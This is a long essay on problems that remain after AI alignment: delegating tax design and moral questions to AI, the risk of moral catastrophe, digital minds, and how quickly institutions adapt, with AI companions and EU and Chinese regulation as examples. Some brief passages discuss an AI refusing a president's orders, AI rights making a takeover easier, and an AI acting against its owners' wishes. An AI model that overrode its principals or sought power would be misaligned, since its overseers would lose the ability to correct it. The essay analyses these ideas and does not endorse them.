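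Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China could promise now that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, particularly if AI is about to make the world enormously richer. But once one country has won, it has no incentive to share. Greater intelligence wouldn't help then, because the deal depends on neither side knowing the outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard.

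People can sometimes postpone a problem until AI is ready to help with it. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would give everyone time to work out who should own the stars. But they would have to negotiate that agreement before the first launch, so even postponing a problem takes work in advance.

Timing isn't the only thing that determines whether delegation would work. There are five questions to ask about any problem that people might leave to AI:

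1. Will AI be able to solve it before it becomes urgent?
2. Can people check the answer?
3. Will the people who control the AI ask for it?
4. Will they act on it?
5. Does having AI solve it defeat the point?

### Designing a tax and passing it

Amodei says tax design is complicated and can go wrong in many ways, which makes it a good job for AI. A system that could replace a bookkeeper could probably also predict how companies would respond to a new tax and find loopholes before the companies' accountants did. People could check much of its work by trying the tax in one region and comparing the revenue with the forecast, or by asking an AI from a rival developer to look for mistakes. If the tax worked badly, a legislature could amend it the following year. Delegating the work also wouldn't make the result less valuable, since few people care whether a person wrote the tax code.

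AI can't settle how much inequality a country should accept, though. If it reported that one tax would fund payments of $30,000 a year to every citizen, while another would fund $40,000 but slow growth, voters would still have to choose between them.

Finance ministries will ask AI for help, but so will companies that want to pay less tax, and the companies may have better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could fix this by changing procurement rules and training staff now.

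The main difficulty would be getting the tax passed. Officials can already consult impartial experts but, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, they choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. A minister who ignores economists because party donors dislike their advice could ignore an AI for the same reason. AI might also design an excellent tax only after people had lost the bargaining power to make the owners of AI pay it. So people need to start building support for some tax of this kind before AI can work out the details.

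### Asking the powerful to give up power

The problem of concentrated power is much harder to delegate to AI. AI could write an excellent constitution, but people would need it before anyone had taken control, and AI might be able to help with a takeover before it could write one. Even if the constitution came in time, the people with the best AI might never ask for it, since a president with a loyal robot army, for example, has no reason to ask how the courts could disarm him.

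Developers could build part of the answer into the AI beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who then orders something that might be unconstitutional. The AI needs a threshold for how confident it must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If it must be nearly certain, the president's lawyers can always raise enough doubt to make it comply. If a slight suspicion is enough, the AI ends up ruling on constitutional questions, though nobody appointed it to do so. An AI could list the arguments for each threshold, but people have to choose one, preferably while neither political party knows who will be president when the threshold matters.

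AI could also make some agreements easier to reach. Rival states sometimes fail to agree because each would have to reveal secrets, which would weaken its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could look at both sides' secrets, report only the deal, and forget everything else. Both states would have to trust the negotiators to forget. The states would also have to want a deal, which is more likely while neither can defeat the other.

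Leaving the whole job to AI would also partly defeat the purpose, because people who worry about gradual disempowerment want to keep their influence. A government run entirely by benevolent AI might treat them very well, but they would have lost that influence.

### A comfortable society that is badly wrong

Even if people pass the tax, keep their votes and find plenty to do, they could be doing something terrible without noticing. Apart from social adjustment, this kind of moral error is the main candidate for the hardest remaining problem.

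*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank. Often these arrangements weren't obviously wrong even to their victims. People lived this way because of their moral beliefs, not because shortages forced them to.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today are also living through a moral catastrophe, and factory farming is their main example. People who disagree with them about animals may still see a catastrophe elsewhere. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children dying from easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality and widespread alienation from work. If even one of these groups is right about its main complaint,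 present society has gone badly wrong while most of its members carry on as normal.

In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog adds that it would be suspicious if atrocities had occurred throughout history and then stopped thirty years ago. He thinks moral errors will reduce the future's expected value more than extinction will, partly because errors matter more as people become more powerful.

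People have also corrected many of their errors. Most countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and further progress might come with wealth and education. This is a good reason for hope, but the victims did much of the correcting, as when slaves revolted and women organised. Animals can't campaign for themselves, and a company could train a conscious AI to say that it is content. So the usual way of discovering a moral catastrophe may fail in the cases most likely to occur.

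### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a "common-sense utopia" with no obvious victims. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this future, which sounds about as good as anyone could ask for, might achieve only a small part of what was possible.

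This could happen through a mistake in population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. If the value of a society is the total wellbeing in it, a much larger but somewhat less happy population might be far better than a smaller one, but if average wellbeing matters too, it might be worse. People could also be wrong about what wellbeing is. They might fill the world with beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom, which would be wonderful if only feelings matter but a terrible waste if other things matter too.

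*No Easy Eutopia* gives a simple model of how one mistake could ruin an otherwise good future. The model scores the future on five factors, which might be happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of other minds, and the use of resources in space. Each score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The value of the future is the five scores multiplied together.

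The average score on each of the five factors is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. With ordinary good luck, we get a future better than three quarters of the others, with a value of only 0.034. That is about 7% of the 0.48 we would get with extraordinary luck, in a future better than 99.9% of the others.

A civilisation that scored 0.9 on all five factors would have a value of 0.59. If it scored 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the treatment of other minds, its value would fall to 0.066. That one mistake would remove almost nine tenths of its value, and its citizens might never notice.

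The model gets this result by multiplying its factors, which is more plausible for some than for others. Happiness and freedom may well each be worth much less without the other. But cruelty to digital minds doesn't seem to make a friendship between two humans less valuable. It seems more natural to count the friendship in full and then subtract the cruelty.

However, the argument doesn't need multiplication if the neglected group is very large, because subtraction can then be just as bad. Suppose 10 billion people have lives worth 1 unit each, and a trillion digital minds have lives worth −0.01 units each. Each digital mind is only slightly worse off than if it didn't exist, but together they cancel out all the value of the human lives.

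It's also pessimistic to assume that the scores are independent. If a society's wisdom determined all five, so that they were always equal, the chance of a value above 0.5 would rise from less than 0.1% to about 13%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success at one challenge to go with success at others, since better collective reasoning would help with most of them. This is a reason to use AI to improve people's reasoning before anyone knows which mistake will matter most.

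### Animals and digital minds

Factory farming might end without much moral progress. Hardly anyone likes the suffering, so people might switch to meat grown without animals if it were cheap and tasted the same. Bentham's Bulldog worries more about wild animals. Most of them live short lives and die painfully from hunger, disease or predators, and most people want to keep nature as it is. The common-sense utopia includes both an untouched natural paradise and very little animal suffering, but it's hard to see how a wilderness full of predators and parasites could have so little suffering.

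Digital minds might outnumber every other kind, and people know even less about what happens inside them. There is no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious. Asking it won't settle the matter, because its training can shape its answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to have reasons to train AI to seem conscious, since customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. They also expect reasons to train it the other way, since owners will find it convenient if an AI denies being conscious or says that it prefers to serve. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to broiler chickens, which have been bred to grow as fast as possible without regard for their interests.

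Giving AI systems full rights could also go wrong, even though it might seem like the cautious choice. If each copy of an AI had a vote, political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest, and humans could soon be a small minority. People might also hand over their civilisation to systems that turn out not to be conscious. Rights also affect safety, because an AI that could own property and pursue its aims openly would have less reason to deceive people but would be better placed to take over if it wanted to.

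An intent-aligned AI wouldn't necessarily prevent any of this. If its owner wanted a million conscious workers who never complained, the AI would help design them.

### Is the standard too demanding?

Many people would object that a world of free and happy people is good enough, even if some stranger world would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this objection seriously. On their measure of value, one future is ten times as good as another if a 10% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is as good as the second for certain. So if the common-sense utopia has less than a tenth of the value of the best future, people should prefer a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction to a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a shorter summary of their argument, they admit that their own intuitions strongly favour the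 guarantee, but they think these intuitions are wrong.

They argue that it's surprisingly hard to spell out an undemanding view that doesn't have strange consequences. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

Someone who finds this absurd might put a limit on how good the future can be, so that one happy solar system already achieves most of the possible value. The result then depends on how they count suffering. If good and bad things have separate limits, a civilisation spread across all those galaxies would lose more than half of the possible value by using even one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. If the limit instead applies to the total after subtracting the bad from the good, small amounts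 of suffering no longer destroy most of the value. But then a million galaxies of misery would cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, and adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

These are real problems for anyone who wants a neat formula, but they don't show that the ordinary judgement is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the last view because its consequences seem strange, but a 90% chance of extinction also seems strange, and it isn't clear why only the first intuition should count. They also consider only views that can rank every pair of gambles and satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, and someone might reasonably doubt that futures can be compared so precisely.

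The objection works best against the claim that people would lose most of the value by leaving distant galaxies empty, since nobody would suffer from that. It is much weaker when applied to factory farms or miserable digital minds. A person who only wants everyone to be free and happy still has to decide who "everyone" includes, and getting that wrong could be a catastrophe even on a very undemanding view of what makes a future good. The possibility of moral errors with real victims is therefore much stronger evidence against the original claim than the possibility of a future less grand than it could have been.

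### Could people or AI solve it in time?

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, doubts that people could solve these problems by researching them now, which they might need to do if they can't rely on AI to correct their moral errors. He thinks philosophers have made depressingly little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years, so he doesn't expect much in the decade or less that may be left before transformative AI. There are also several post-alignment problems, and failing to solve any one of them could be catastrophic, but most research helps with only one. If there were six, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all would be under 2%. Dickens would rather pause AI development, though he doubts that this is achievable.

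Dickens may be too pessimistic about some of the problems. A LessWrong commenter on *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* objects that most of them aren't so mysterious, and that getting AI to value animal welfare is more a matter of governance. That seems right, since people can learn how much hens suffer in cages, and ban the cages, without settling population ethics. Dickens is more convincing about questions where nobody knows what progress would look like, such as what makes a system conscious. Another commenter points out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and other scholars to work on these problems, and none has done so.

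Dickens also doubts that AI will do the philosophy for us, because developers don't know how to grade it. An expert can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but it's much less clear that anyone can rank Kant against Hume. Dickens thinks these problems need better work than either of them produced. He also expects AI to be good at AI research before it is good at philosophy. If so, AI could become vastly more powerful before it can work out how that power should be used.

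In the comments on the essay, calebp replies that human-level AI can solve any problem people can, and adds that very powerful AI might be worse at philosophy than at tasks that are easier to evaluate, but would almost by definition be better at it than people are now. This is a good reply about ability, because philosophers need to notice bad inferences and think of awkward counterexamples, and an AI that could do everything else would surely have those skills.

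But AI that is better at philosophy won't be much use if nobody can recognise that its philosophy is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could earn trust through a good record on questions whose answers people can check, such as forecasts and mathematics, and that this trust might extend to more controversial subjects. Such a record would show that the AI reasons well, but not that its moral views are good, since someone can be brilliant at mathematics and have appalling moral views.

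A more direct test would be to train an AI only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it came to condemn slavery. If it did, that would be encouraging, but it would only show that the AI could reach conclusions people now accept. If an AI told us we were making an equally serious mistake today, many of us would probably take this as evidence that it was broken.

People also have to ask the question. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one reader argues that nobody needs the answers yet, because if developers solve alignment and a basically well-intentioned person ends up in charge, that person can arrange a long period of reflection to find them. This plan is sensible if that person sees the need for reflection. But most people who have lived through moral catastrophes were probably well-intentioned and felt no need to reflect on them. Someone who thinks it's obvious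 that software can't suffer might never ask an AI whether that's true.

Even a correct answer to a moral question might change very little. Dickens says there is a near-consensus among moral philosophers that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to imagine world leaders following an AI's advice to fill the universe with happy digital minds. There is some evidence that AI can change people's opinions. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4, an older language model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But giving up a conspiracy theory doesn't require the kind of sacrifice that giving up meat or a million unpaid digital workers would.

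Building an AI that works out what is right and does it, whatever its owners want, could avoid all these difficulties. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter says that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the remaining problems. Someone replies that almost nobody is working on this, only on intent alignment. An AI that ignored its owners' wishes would also be frightening if it were wrong, because they couldn't overrule it.

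Delegating a problem to AI wouldn't defeat the purpose if the aim is to relieve the suffering of other beings. A hen released from a cage is just as well off if the farmer freed her because an AI told him to. Choosing the ideals of a whole civilisation is different. If people adopted an AI's answer without understanding it, they would have no way to notice if it was mistaken, and some would think working out the answer was part of what made it worth having.

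Moral error is therefore arguably the hardest remaining problem, at least among those that leave people comfortable. People who lose their income or purpose will know that something is wrong, but they may not notice a moral error. Moral error is also more of a social and psychological problem than it first appears. If calebp is right that AI can do the philosophy, people will still have to want the answer, believe it and give something up because of it.

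### Purpose that AI can't supply

Personal purpose is almost the opposite case. It can wait longer than the other problems, since people who are bored or lonely this year can try something else next year. They also have good reason to ask for help, because they will benefit from it themselves. An AI might notice that the bookkeeper enjoyed teaching her junior colleagues, and introduce her to five people nearby who want to learn something she knows. She could judge for herself whether this helped.

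Her own judgement would be less reliable if the AI could also change what she wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology for shaping preferences to come late in the technological explosion, and think there is little value in preparing for it now. But it would make the results of delegation very hard to check, because people could be satisfied with the results only because an AI had changed their preferences.

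The hardest question about purpose is whether having AI solve the problem would defeat the point. Suppose an AI keeps the accounts of the bookkeeper's village choir and leaves mistakes for her to find. She spends every Thursday correcting them and feels useful again. Then she discovers that the AI made the mistakes for her sake, and the job loses most of its value, even though the hours are as pleasant as before. The AI could give her an honest version of the job by leaving the accounts alone, but only if the choir agreed to have a person do them. She needs the other singers to want her help, which AI can't do on their behalf.

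## How fast institutions and customs adapt

Social adjustment may be hard mainly because it is slow. A choir could decide at one rehearsal that it wanted a person rather than an AI to keep its accounts. A national health service deciding which jobs to keep for people would need years of consultation, new contracts and retraining, and the AI it had planned for might be obsolete by the time it finished.

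Societies usually adapt to a new technology in five steps. The technology spreads, some harm or waste appears, somebody measures it, people change their rules and habits, and officials enforce the new rules. With cars, drivers hit pedestrians, the police counted the casualties, legislators set speed limits, and officers fined people who broke them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom rose and later fell. It attributes the drop in deaths partly to speed limits and safety campaigns, so pedestrians learning to be careful doesn't fully explain it.

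Each step takes time, and how much harm a delay causes depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a product harms 1,000 people in its first year and twice as many each year after that, until officials stop it. If they take five years, it harms 31,000 people. If they take three, it harms 7,000, so acting two years sooner prevents more than three quarters of the harm. If the product harmed a steady 1,000 people a year, acting two years sooner would prevent only two fifths of it. A society that adapts at the same pace as earlier generations could therefore do much worse than they did if the technology spreads faster.

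### Factories and electricity

American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity. Devine (1983) dates the first use of an electric motor in a factory to about 1884. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

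In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section, which drove a group of machines. They gained much more once they gave every machine its own motor. They could then place the machines in the order the work required, on a single floor, in a lighter building that didn't have to support the shafts. They could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

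But an owner who wanted all this usually needed a new factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still worked. Owners also needed cheap electricity, which arrived after about 1914, partly because political changes let regional power companies escape control by individual towns and attract investment. For about thirty years before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, when many firms built new plants, it grew more than 5% a year faster. David and Wright credit both electricity and the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had made labour expensive and given employers a reason to use it better.

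AI should spread faster than electricity did, since a firm can install software without rebuilding its walls. Reorganising the work could still take a long time. An insurance company that gives every clerk an AI assistant but keeps the same forms, departments and approvals resembles a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts. Cowen thinks AI won't need the forty years that electricity did, but he also thinks some people he knows at Anthropic are very wrong to expect everything to change within a year or two, because the "human bottlenecks are slow".

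New organisations can skip much of the delay, as new factories did. They don't have to persuade existing staff to change how they work. Cowen mentions that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, advertised for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of an entire think tank.

The main loss from electricity's slow spread was some output that factory owners could have had sooner. This delay was fairly harmless, and it gave other people more time to get used to the change.

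### Sixty years of lagging wages

Slow adjustment was harder on British workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, at about the time it was ending. On Allen's figures, real wages didn't grow between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work at 15 in 1800 could have reached 45 without seeing average pay rise.

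Allen attributes the lag in wages more to a shortage of capital than to slow institutions. In his model, the new inventions made capital more valuable, which raised profits. Owners saved and invested part of these profits, but it took decades to build up enough capital for wages to rise as fast as output. Parliament could have moved income from owners to workers, but this might have reduced the investment that eventually raised wages. Other historians give more weight to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

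The economic historian Gregory Clark doubts that there was a pause. He estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, which would make workers the main winners of the industrial revolution. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing and relies on the more widely used estimates. If Allen is right, a country can grow richer for two generations before most of its workers get much of the benefit.

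Workers may not catch up again this time. British wages rose because employers still needed workers. If AI removes that need, waiting for wages to rise would be a poor policy.

### Forecasts for AI

Forecasts of how fast AI will change society differ by decades. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He suspects that AI will be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years, but his prediction allows for companies that are slow to adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan instead expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

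| Forecaster | What will change | How long it will take | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years from 2025 | Slow adoption only buys time |
| Cowen | Every human institution | Probably less than 40 years, but more than one or two | People face a long and tiring period of rebuilding |
| Narayanan | Work and the wider economy | Decades | Governments should improve resilience and help AI spread |

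These forecasts are about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Banks could stop hiring trainees within four years while universities took thirty years to change their degrees. The sectors that Cowen expects to adjust very slowly, including government, universities and healthcare, are also the ones that would have to retrain the young bankers, pay their benefits and treat their depression. If jobs disappear much faster than these sectors can provide help, slow adoption in the economy as a whole will leave less time to adjust than Narayanan's forecast suggests.

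Universities are already struggling to adapt to AI. Lichtenberg reports Cowen's complaint that he and his fellow teachers worry about students using AI to cheat on tasks they won't be doing in two or three years. Cowen may be too quick to dismiss those tasks, because a student can learn to think by writing an essay that nobody needs. But universities that spend those years catching cheats will still have to work out what to teach.

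Figures on AI use by American firms don't settle the disagreement. The share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). It would reach 80% in 2036 if it kept rising by six percentage points a year, or in late 2030 if it kept growing by the same proportion. Eight months is too short a period to choose between these projections, and adoption often speeds up and then slows down. Under either projection, AI would spread much faster than electricity, which took thirty years to go from under 5% of factory power to nearly 80%.

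A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or AI has replaced its whole accounts department. Amodei could be right about entry-level jobs if a few very large employers stopped hiring beginners, even if most firms never used AI. Narayanan could also be right if nearly every firm bought AI tools by 2030 but then took another twenty years to reorganise around them.

### Rebuilding badly

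Cowen also worries about how well people will rebuild their institutions. He says almost any building in Buffalo, New York, from before 1940 is gorgeous, while the later ones are ugly banks and parking structures, even though the people who built those lived in a rich country that was good at building things. He admires the short American constitution, apart from its treatment of slavery, but would "run away screaming" if Americans had to rewrite it today, because new constitutions seem to run to 250 pages.

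Buffalo is one city, Cowen is judging it by his own taste, and he accepts that some rebuilding has gone well. But his examples show why faster adaptation isn't always better. Factory owners could look at a competitor's new plant before building their own, and Henry Ford openly promoted his assembly-line methods, so a good layout could spread without a bad one ruining everyone. A country can't try out ten constitutions at once, and if it adopts a bad one in a hurry, the people who benefit from it may be able to stop anyone from correcting it.

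Slow adaptation can help when people use the time to test things. It is most harmful when they lose something while they wait, such as the bargaining power they would need for a fair settlement later.

### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, have already gone through most of the five steps. Replika, one of the first popular ones, launched in 2017. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

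The public learned of possible harm from chatbots mainly through individual cases. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its role-playing chatbots and killed himself. A case like this can alert people to a possible serious problem, but it can't establish how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused the harm.

Researchers then tried to measure dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues describe a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended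 to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

Most worryingly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. But Fang and colleagues didn't control how much each person used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether they would have been better off without one. The trial also used ChatGPT, a general assistant, and people may become more attached to a product designed to be their girlfriend.

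For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Jason Phang and colleagues used automated tools to search more than 3 million ordinary conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. An average can hide a problem like this. If 100 million people used an AI companion and 1% became seriously dependent, a million people would be harmed even though the typical user was fine.

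There is also evidence that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that users continued to benefit over a week. But a week is too short to show long-term effects, and companions could help people feel better each evening while leaving them more isolated after two years. In an essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Heart & Soul*, the sociologist Aneesh Aneesh argues that companions may deepen the isolation they relieve because they offer immediate emotional rewards without friction. That is an expert's opinion, and nobody has yet shown that it happens to most users.

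China's internet regulator acted without waiting for better evidence. In December 2025 it published draft rules for human-like AI services that would require providers to warn users against excessive use and intervene when users showed signs of addiction. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before that, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing some of their products.

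These rules came nearly nine years after Replika, but the draft became law in less than seven months, so legislating was not the slowest step. Researchers took about eight years to produce large trials, which were still too short to answer the main question. A two-year trial would be more informative, but the product it tested might no longer be sold by the time it ended.

It is too early to judge whether the rules work. They may protect some teenagers from dependence, but if companies comply by removing companions, people who benefit from them will lose them too.

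Families can change their habits sooner than governments can change the law. Marina Cortês, an astrophysicist at the University of Lisbon, writes in *Heart & Soul* that her family asks whether an activity would make sense to cave people around a campfire. A family can adopt a rule like that immediately and at no cost. But it works best for people who already have a family to sit with, and they aren't the people most likely to depend on a chatbot.

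### Postponement in Europe

The European Union has moved much more slowly on a much broader law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The duties for most high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier of those dates is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

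Postponement can be sensible, because a company can't easily prove that its hiring system is fair and accurate until engineers have agreed on how to test it. Enforcing the duties too early might create a lot of paperwork without making hiring much fairer. But better rules at the end of 2027 won't help a job applicant whom a bad system rejected early that year.

The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, less than five months after it came into force. Bernardi and colleagues cite reports of both harms from 2023, so even these bans took about three years. They were still easier to introduce than rules for hiring systems, because hardly anyone defends such material and its harm is clear without a technical standard.

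China can act faster than the EU partly because its government doesn't have to persuade an elected parliament and 27 member states. For the same reason, it can also impose a bad rule quickly, and people have few ways to object. Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence, and lists both hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy as dangers. Removing every delay would also remove the hearings and votes through which people learn that a rule will hurt them.

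### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find responses that don't depend on controlling the AI. They divide the path to harm into steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it becomes available to more people, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Most work on the risks of advanced AI focuses on the first two steps, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" only for measures that act on the later steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

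These measures can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The last column below applies the same categories to dependence on AI companions.

| Type of measure | Fraudulent emails | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff contact details harder to find | Give lonely people more chances to meet others |
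| Defend against the initial harm | Train staff to recognise the emails, and restrict access to secrets | Teach users and their families to notice dependence early |
| Remedy the damage | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful | Offer counselling to people who have become dependent |

Warnings inside a companion app change the product. They can work well while a few companies supply most companions, but they won't protect someone who downloads a model and runs it at home with the warnings removed. A good youth club, by contrast, helps teenagers whichever companion they would otherwise have used. Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection at the Clayton Christensen Institute, complains in *Heart & Soul* that society tells lonely people to become less lonely on their own.

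Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI itself to become less effective as AI gets cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million at least in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can train such models, and governments will find it much harder to supervise thousands of developers than a handful. Controls can also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses in order to hinder terrorists is also less useful to medical students.

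This argument supports using both kinds of measure, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend, but not relying on adaptation alone. They suggest that a country could rerun an election after severe AI-driven manipulation, though their framework is a way to think of possible responses, and they don't claim that any of their examples would work. A country can't undo a pandemic. When a harm is irreversible, adaptation is limited to avoidance and defence, and it may still be easiest to stop the dangerous capability from spreading.

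### What the Elon essays can show

*Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, is a large collection of expert essays on how people might cope with AI. It reports that the vast majority of respondents called for leaders to work together on a "resilience infrastructure". This is weaker support for preparing society now than it appears to be.

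The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* describes the exercise as non-scientific. The researchers invited more than 4,000 people, who could pass the invitation on, and 386 answered at least part of the questionnaire. People who worry about AI or study resilience may have been more likely to respond. The essay question also encouraged respondents to recommend action by asking, "What actions must we take right now to reinforce human and systems resilience?"

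The respondents disagreed about how well people would cope. About 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient in adjusting to AI, and 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. Similarly, 31% thought most people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence over their lives, and 32% thought the opposite. These percentages describe only the people who answered, so they don't measure the probability that society will adapt or the views of experts in general.

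The essays are more useful for their ideas and objections. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Work Quake*, James Hutson of Lindenwood University expects a sharp social and economic dislocation by about 2030, and wants income support and retraining on the scale of governments' response to COVID-19. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council thinks people will take to their new abilities "like fish to water", and that most objections will come from older people and those whose livelihoods suffer.

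Downes is confident because he expects most AI to become a hidden part of other products, and thinks people won't object to what they don't see, just as they accept child labour in the making of their electronics. He may well be right, but customs can then adapt too quickly, with people getting used to something they ought to have stopped. So a survey that found everyone content with AI wouldn't show that they had adapted well.

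### Preparing for unknown changes

Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to adapt "resilience" and want governments, companies and others to build more of it. An obvious objection is that nobody can prepare for changes they can't foresee. In 2016, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. A health service that took his advice would have been short of radiologists ten years later.

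This is a good objection to relying entirely on one forecast, but it is less convincing against preparations that would be useful under many. A government that could send money to any resident within a week could do so after a flood, an epidemic or a wave of layoffs. Better statistics would help too. Amodei points out that government data on AI adoption lack detail and aren't published often enough. More frequent figures would be just as valuable if they showed that he was wrong about jobs.

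General preparation works best against new versions of familiar problems, such as lost income, fraud and addictive products, which governments already know something about. A fast payments system wouldn't help anyone decide whether an AI is conscious, or who should command an army of machines. People need to work on those problems specifically, even though some of the work will be wasted.

"Resilience" can also become a name for every good quality a person might have. The Elon questionnaire divided it into eight dimensions, including emotional steadiness, a sense of purpose and moral courage. These are all worth having, but a government could spend heavily on promoting moral courage without anyone being able to tell whether it had worked.

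A government would be easier to judge by how long it takes to complete each of the five steps. As a drill, officials could invent a harmful AI product and time how long they take to find out how many people use it, get the company's data, start a trial, and establish who has the legal power to act. They don't need to predict which product will actually cause harm. If the drill shows that companies can refuse to hand over their data, for example, legislators can fix that before a real case occurs.

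## How to divide effort between safety and adaptation

A donor wants to spend $10 million on helping people live well with advanced AI. She could pay researchers to study why AI agents exceed their instructions, or pay lawyers to draft rules on who may command an army of robots. To choose, she needs to know how much difference her money would make to each problem, not just which problem is larger. Heart disease kills far more people than rabies, but vaccinating dogs in a region where nobody has done it before may save more lives than opening another heart clinic in a rich city.

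Philanthropists often estimate how much good more work on a problem would do by multiplying its scale (how much good it would do to solve it), its neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and its tractability (how much of it more effort would solve). Even an enormous problem can be a poor place to spend the next dollar if thousands of people are already working on it or nobody knows how to make progress.

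### Surviving and Flourishing

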